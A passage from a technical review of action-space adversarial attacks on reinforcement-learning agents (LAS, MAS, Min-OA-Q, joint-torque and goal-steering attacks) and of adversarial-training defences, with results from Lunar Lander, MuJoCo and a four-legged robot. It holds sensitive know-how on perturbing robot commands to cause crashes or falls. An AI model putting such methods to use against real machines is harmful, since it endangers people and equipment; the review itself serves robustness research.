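Lee and colleagues also propose LAS as a diagnostic tool. An engineer could use it to find which actuators receive most of the perturbation and protect those first. They added up the perturbations to each command over whole episodes, with B = 4 and H = 5. In Lunar Lander, the main engine received more perturbation than the side engines in all but one episode against the PPO agent. The main engine also received more in the attack on the Double DQN agent. In Bipedal Walker, the left hip received the most perturbation in the majority of episodes against the Double DQN agent.

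In one unexpected failure, the PPO lander reached the ground, then rose again and hovered until the episode ended. After about 270 timesteps, the attack perturbed only the main engine. The lander never received its landing bonus because, according to Gymnasium's documentation, a landing counts only when the craft has come to rest.

The engine's design makes this failure easy to cause. The masses and forces in *lunar_lander.py* imply that the craft hovers at about 57% of full power. The main engine never runs below 50%, so it supports nearly nine tenths of the craft's weight as soon as it turns on. A tiny change in the engine command can therefore turn a free fall into a slow descent.

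The main engine is probably a weak point, but the amount of perturbation it received doesn't prove it. Lee and colleagues infer that the attack stopped perturbing the side engines because doing so would not have lowered the reward any further. But the PPO attack doesn't calculate that effect on reward. It usually puts the most perturbation on the command that the agent varies least, whether or not precision matters there. The agreement between the PPO and Double DQN results is stronger evidence, since the two attacks rely on different surrogates.

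Lee and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would give the whole budget to one actuator at a time and compare the scores. The robot has the same motors on both sides and starts with both legs in the same position, so any greater weakness in the left hip must come mostly from the gait this agent happened to learn. Another training run could produce an agent that depends on its right hip. An engineer could use the result to protect this agent, but not to decide which motor to reinforce on every robot of the same design.

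### Budget and horizon

Lee and colleagues expected the lead of LAS over MAS to shrink at high budgets. For the PPO agent in Lunar Lander, the main text describes the lead as shrinking as the budget grows, but the caption to the main results describes it as growing. In the supplement, with H = 5, the lead grows steadily when LAS uses ℓ2 in space and levels off after B = 3 when it uses ℓ1. They attribute the levelling-off to ℓ1 putting most of the perturbation into one engine, where adding more eventually makes no difference.

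LAS's lead over MAS must rise and then fall as the budget grows, because neither attack has any effect with no budget and both can ruin any agent with an unlimited one. Budgets of 3 to 5 may be too low to show much of the fall for this agent. For other agents, according to the supplement, the lead at H = 5 disappeared beyond a certain budget. LAS never did worse than MAS on average in these comparisons, but they include only the stronger versions of LAS, which use ℓ2 projection in time.

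The horizon had a less consistent effect. Attacks with H = 10 were generally weaker than attacks with H = 5, which is unsurprising because the same B has to last twice as long. This comparison changes both the average budget per timestep and how far ahead the attacker plans. The MuJoCo experiments include a fairer comparison that Lee and colleagues don't discuss. B = 2 with H = 5 and B = 4 with H = 10 both allow an average of 0.4 per timestep, so any difference between the two LAS results would come from planning over a longer window and being free to move more of the budget around within it.

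In some cases the longer horizon did more damage, which Lee and colleagues attribute to differences in how the agents fail. Attacks on the PPO lander kept its engines firing, so it lost points over a long time, whereas attacks on the Double DQN lander made it crash at once, ending the episode before it could lose many more points.

The scoring rules in *lunar_lander.py* support this explanation. The simulator rewards *changes* in position, speed and tilt, so a craft that hovers loses nothing for being far from the pad. It does lose points for fuel in proportion to engine power, about 0.17 per timestep at hovering power. After about 580 timesteps, or 12 seconds, these deductions add up to about 100 points, the same as the penalty for a crash. A craft that hovers for long enough can therefore score lower than one that is destroyed, so an attacker who wants to destroy the craft would rank these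 attacks differently from one who wants to lower the score.

### Planning or uneven spending

A LAS attacker spends its budget unevenly even when looking ahead gives no reason to prefer one timestep to another. Suppose the simulation finds five large raw perturbations of equal size. With B = 3 and ℓ2 projection in time, the algorithm as printed spends about 1.34, 0.83, 0.48, 0.25 and 0.10, because the attacker replans at each timestep and divides only the remaining budget. MAS spends 0.6 each time, so the LAS attacker starts every window with a perturbation more than twice as strong as any in MAS.

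At these settings, B = 3 and H = 5, only LAS harmed the PPO lander. An attacker without a simulator could follow the same declining schedule, or save the budget for moments when the agent strongly prefers one action to another, as Lin and colleagues did with attacks on observations. Lee and colleagues tested neither approach, and their only baseline besides MAS was the random attack, which has the same limit at every timestep. The experiments therefore show that distributing the budget unevenly, as LAS did, worked better than distributing it evenly, but not how much of the advantage came from looking ahead.

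## Later tests of the finding and training agents to resist

The comparison between LAS and MAS rests on one laboratory's experiments. Tan and colleagues, from that laboratory, later used MAS again but not LAS. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) cite the original paper in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* but run neither attack. None of the other studies below repeats the comparison, but they offer related evidence by testing attacks that plan ahead under different rules, usually against different agents. None of them gives the attacker a budget to divide among timesteps, the defining feature of LAS.

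### A test of anticipation

The closest later test is by Nie and colleagues, who attacked simulated MuJoCo robots. They trained each kind of agent from at least ten random seeds, which the original experiments did not do. Some agents used PPO, and others used TD3, which learns Q-functions and a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. At every timestep, the attacker could shift each motor command by at most ε (an ℓ∞ limit).

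Two of their attacks choose the shift that gives the lowest value of a learned Q-function, or critic. Min-Q uses an ordinary critic:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the agent's own next action and E denotes an average over chance. This critic assumes that nobody will interfere after the current timestep, as the MAS objective does. Min-Q is still a better-informed attack than MAS on a PPO agent, because it estimates reward, whereas MAS uses only the agent's action probabilities.

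Min-OA-Q, where OA stands for "optimal adversary", uses a critic that expects the attack to continue:

Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[min Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)], with the minimum over all shifts δ within the limit.

Because the minimum is inside the recursion, the value of a shift includes the harm that the worst later shifts can add. An attacker with this critic can tilt a lander at one moment so that a burst of thrust does more harm at the next, which LAS could do only by chance. Nie and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the equation converges to the agent's value under the strongest possible attacker, although a neural network only approximates that value.

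These are the average scores of agents with no special training:

| Task | Agent | No attack | Random noise | Min-Q | Min-OA-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | PPO | 4324 | 4283 | 2511 | 1319 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3180 | 2916 | 1551 | 1473 |
| Ant | PPO | 2964 | 2429 | 540 | −114 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 3953 | 3925 | 1938 | 740 |
| Hopper | TD3 | 3155 | 2145 | 1110 | 621 |
| Ant | TD3 | 5548 | 5447 | 3435 | 719 |
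| Half-Cheetah | TD3 | 9745 | 8985 | 5984 | 2941 |

Min-OA-Q did the most damage in every row. In Walker2d, random noise hardly affected the PPO agent, while Min-Q reduced its score by 42% and Min-OA-Q by 69%. Min-OA-Q's lead over Min-Q is unclear only for the PPO agent in Hopper, where the two attacks differ by 78 points and the standard errors are 388 and 170. The Hopper task itself can't explain why anticipation added so little there, because it added much more against the TD3 agent in the same task.

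The attack could probably shift each command by at most 0.2 in Walker2d and Hopper, where commands run from −1 to 1. Nie and colleagues list that limit for both tasks, and a separate test of the TD3 agent in Walker2d at 0.2 gives the same scores as the main results. The limit is an inference for the PPO agents. Shifting all six motor commands in Walker2d by 0.2 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 0.49, which is within the 0.2 to 0.8 range of per-step budgets in the original MuJoCo experiments.

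The separate test also varied the limit. Min-OA-Q's lead over Min-Q was 1,084 points at a limit of 0.1, 1,198 at 0.2, 601 at 0.3 and 385 at 0.4. One would expect LAS's lead over MAS to rise and fall in the same way.

These results make it more plausible that anticipation helps an attacker. They can't show that dividing a budget unevenly helps, because the limit was the same at every timestep, which Nie and colleagues list as a limitation. Min-OA-Q therefore can't save budget for later timesteps as LAS can, though unlike LAS it can prepare for later perturbations. Some of the gap between the two critics may also come from their training data. Nie and colleagues trained the Min-OA-Q critic on episodes with the attack under way, so its data included the awkward states that an attacked robot reaches. If the ordinary critic was trained mostly on undisturbed walking, its estimates would be less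 accurate in those states.

### Attacks on legged robots

A change to a robot's actions can be harmful even if it stays constant over time. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, multiplied each joint's torque command by a factor 1 + δᵢ that stayed fixed for the whole episode, as a badly calibrated motor might. They searched for the most harmful factors by running the simulator repeatedly, averaging 100 walks for each candidate, so they did not need the agent's weights or a surrogate reward. The best of their three search methods was differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and recombines the most harmful ones.

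The four-legged Ant lost much of its reward once the factors could deviate by 30% or more, while the two-legged Humanoid lost none even at 50%. Otomo and colleagues suggest that the Humanoid fell so often in training that it learned how not to fall. The search may also have failed to find harmful factors, since the Humanoid has 17 joints to the Ant's eight and differential evolution did no better on it than random guessing.

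The most harmful setting for the Ant strengthened the joints of three legs by between 33% and 49% and barely changed the fourth, which unbalanced the gait. Across the final population, the attacks mainly targeted the leg that this agent relied on most for walking. This result is better evidence of a weak point than the perturbation totals from LAS, because the search measured the loss of reward directly. It also fits the suspicion that such weak points depend on the gait an agent happened to learn.

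The evidence from a physical robot comes from *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, in which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained attackers against controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The attackers falsified the robot's sense of its own orientation, changed the user's steering commands or pushed the body with external forces. They never altered the commands that the controller sent to the motors.

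In one simulated setting, a robot with a simple controller and no vision walked across flat ground while forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis pushed its body. Four standard tests, using constant pushes, random pushes, maximum pushes and short impacts, caused no failure in 1,000 trials. The learned attacker made the robot fall every time. However, the attacker could change its push at every control step, while the random and maximum pushes changed only once every two seconds, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its success came from planning.

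Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the same simulated robot, using joysticks that controlled both pushes and steering commands. Three succeeded, the fastest in an average of 4 seconds. A learned attacker limited to five changes per second took 1.38 seconds.

The second controller was much sturdier and had been part of a winning entry in an underground robotics competition. In simulation, within realistic limits, attacking a single channel was never enough to make the robot fall, but attacking any two was. On the real robot, steering changes combined with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees made it lose its balance, but errors of up to 2 degrees did not. Ordinary sensor errors on flat ground peaked at close to 3 degrees.

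Shi and colleagues also tried an attacker trained only to lower the controller's reward. It learned to disrupt the robot's speed tracking and waste torque, but it didn't make the robot fall. Lunar Lander has the same problem, since hovering can lose more points than crashing. An engineer who judges safety by the reward lost to LAS or Min-OA-Q may therefore miss the failures that matter most.

### Steering an agent to the attacker's goal

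MAS and LAS only lower the agent's reward. Members of the same laboratory later built an attack that steers the agent toward a place the attacker chooses. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained a second agent to add perturbations to the actions of a simulated robot driving to a goal. The attacking agent earned reward for bringing the robot closer to a different place and lost reward whenever the robot reached its own goal. The attacker doesn't need the victim agent's weights, but does need a working copy of that agent, or a substitute, to train against.

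The tests used two robots, a simple one called Point and a wheeled one called Car, and two versions of the attacker. One attacker observed the victim's state and actions, while the other observed only the victim's actions and the distance to the attacker's goal. The table gives the average number of goals reached in 1,000 timesteps, with the attacker's goals first and the victim's second. A new pair of goals appeared after each success.

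| Minimum distance between goals | Point, state and actions | Point, actions only | Car, state and actions | Car, actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.22 / 2.66 | 11.12 / 0.78 | 1.46 / 3.62 | 5.46 / 4.74 |
| 1.0 | 5.88 / 2.32 | 11.28 / 0.50 | 1.52 / 3.12 | 5.20 / 4.54 |
| 1.5 | 5.30 / 1.84 | 11.30 / 0.58 | 1.32 / 3.26 | 4.76 / 3.92 |

The attacker with less information did better in every case. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues propose that the actions already contain what the attacker needs and that the rest acts as noise. Such noise would hurt by making the attack harder to learn, since an attacker could always ignore information it doesn't need. Only two of the five attackers that saw Point's state reached high rewards in training, compared with four of the five that saw only its actions, so the averages mostly reflect how often training succeeded.

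Among 20 Car agents, those that more often sent commands at the limits of their range, −1 or 1, resisted attacks better, giving the attacker less reward. This is probably because a command already at its limit can't be pushed further in that direction, so half of the attacker's options do nothing. However, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues point out that such on-off control wears out physical parts, which would be a drawback in a real machine.

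### Training against the attacker

*Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) reports that the inventors of MAS and LAS speculated that nobody could defend against these attacks, because the action space is independent of the policy. The second preprint version of the MAS and LAS paper contains no such statement, though another version might. The argument is weak in any case, because an agent sees the state that follows a perturbed action and can learn to leave itself room for correction. The survey's next paragraph also describes a defence that halved an attacker's success.

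Tan and colleagues report the most direct counterexample. They used adversarial training, in which an agent practises under the attack it will face. They trained PPO agents in Lunar Lander while MAS perturbed every action with a per-step budget of 1, using seven agents for each norm and 15,000 episodes. On their scale, a score of 2.5 to 3 means the craft landed and shut off its engines, and a score below 1 means it crashed or flew away.

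Under ℓ1 attacks, ordinary agents averaged 0.74, while agents trained against those attacks averaged 2.39. Under ℓ2 attacks, the corresponding averages were 0.60 and 2.00. Without an attack, ordinary agents averaged 2.21. Training against ℓ1 attacks left this unchanged, and training against ℓ2 attacks reduced it to 1.74. Tan and colleagues think ℓ2 attacks are harder to learn from because they disturb both engine commands at once, which is consistent with agents taking about twice as many episodes to settle under them.

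Both groups of trained agents scored higher under attack than without one. They had faced a perturbation at every step of training, so undisturbed flight was unfamiliar to them. Such agents might cope badly with an intermittent attack, such as LAS with ℓ1 projection in time.

Tan and colleagues did not test LAS, and a second reason to doubt that the protection would carry over is that LAS can use larger perturbations than the agents faced in training. The training perturbations were never larger than 1. With the same average budget, 5 over five timesteps, a LAS attacker under ℓ2 can apply a first perturbation of about 2.24 if the five raw perturbations are equally large.

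Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues found adversarial training harder to get working. Training the victim and attacker together from scratch failed, and so did training a new victim against an already trained attacker. They succeeded with transfer learning, taking a victim that could already drive and training it further under attack. With goals at least 0.5 apart, the attacker's successes fell from 10.82 to 6.04 per episode, and the victim reached 5.72 of its own goals instead of 0.96. Without an attack, the victim's count fell by about 18%, from 11.5 to 9.44. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between seeds.

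The halving may also overstate how well the defence works. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues seem to have tested the improved victim against the old attacker, although they expect an attacker to work less well on a changed victim until the attacker is retrained. Shi and colleagues trained their more robust controller further, with attacks in 5% of that training, and then trained new attackers against it. The new attackers failed even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the controller followed its speed commands about as well as before.

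### Two formulations and a worst-case critic

Tessler and colleagues trained agents against two forms of action perturbation. In the probabilistic form, PR-MDP, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. The noisy form, NR-MDP, uses the α-weighted blend of the two actions described earlier. They chose α = 0.1 for both, so the PR-MDP adversary takes full control in about one timestep in ten, while the NR-MDP adversary can shift the command by at most 0.2 at every timestep. PR-MDP therefore resembles a few strong pushes and NR-MDP many weak ones, although the pushes in PR-MDP come at random times that the adversary doesn't choose.

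In PR-MDP, some fixed rule from states to actions is always optimal, and Tessler and colleagues prove that their exact algorithm finds the best value. In NR-MDP, the agent may have to randomize, because an adversary who knows its exact action can choose the blend accordingly. Their neural-network version only approximates the exact algorithm, so they can't guarantee that it converges and call it a heuristic. It trains only fixed rules, which may do worse than the best policy in NR-MDP.

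The trained agents were tested with random actions and altered body masses, but never with a deliberate attack. Both forms of adversarial training beat ordinary training in most MuJoCo tasks, even with no disturbance. PR-MDP did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task.

Later experiments found greater drawbacks to adversarial training. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) trained agents with NR-MDP, where α sets the adversary's share of the action. At α = 0.2, scores without disturbances dropped sharply in Hopper and Half-Cheetah. At α = 0.01, the scores held up, but in most tasks the agents coped less well with altered masses. Liu and colleagues therefore adjust the adversary's share during training.

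Nie and colleagues train a resistant agent without training a separate adversary. The agent learns to increase a weighted mixture of the values from two critics, an ordinary one for undisturbed reward and the worst-case critic Q_adv. For TD3, when the two critics would change the policy in conflicting ways, the method removes the conflicting part of each change. In a simple maze, ordinary TD3 learned a path close to the walls, while the agent with the worst-case critic stayed farther away, so a small push was less likely to cause a collision.

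The next table compares TD3 agents with and without this critic, and the better of Tessler's two methods for each task and condition. The first score is without an attack and the second is under the Min-OA-Q attack.

| Task | Ordinary TD3 | Better of PR-MDP and NR-MDP | Worst-case critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
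| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| Half-Cheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

In Ant and Half-Cheetah, agents trained with Tessler's methods scored lower than ordinary agents, even under attack. Nie and colleagues used the recommended settings, which Tessler and colleagues had tuned on Hopper with an older learning algorithm, so better tuning might close some of the gap.

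The worst-case critic did not reduce reward when there was no attack, but it nearly tripled the training time in Walker2d for the same number of steps. Its protection was partial, since the strongest attack still reduced the defended agent's score by 54% in Ant and by about three quarters in the other tasks. The improvement in Half-Cheetah is smaller than the standard errors. Defended PPO agents lost from 25% of their score in Hopper to 83% in Ant.

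Protection also weakened quickly against attacks stronger than those used in training. The defended Walker2d agent, trained for shifts of up to 0.2, scored 1172 under Min-OA-Q at that limit and 351 at 0.4. An attacker allowed to save up its budget could reach the higher strength at chosen moments without raising the average.

A standard benchmark would make such tests routine, but at least one recent candidate omits them. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a shared library for testing trained agents and reports results for 192 combinations of attack and defence, some in Lunar Lander. All of the attacks alter observations, and the defences work only by cleaning observations up. Such defences can't help an agent that sees its true state but whose commands are changed on the way to the motors.
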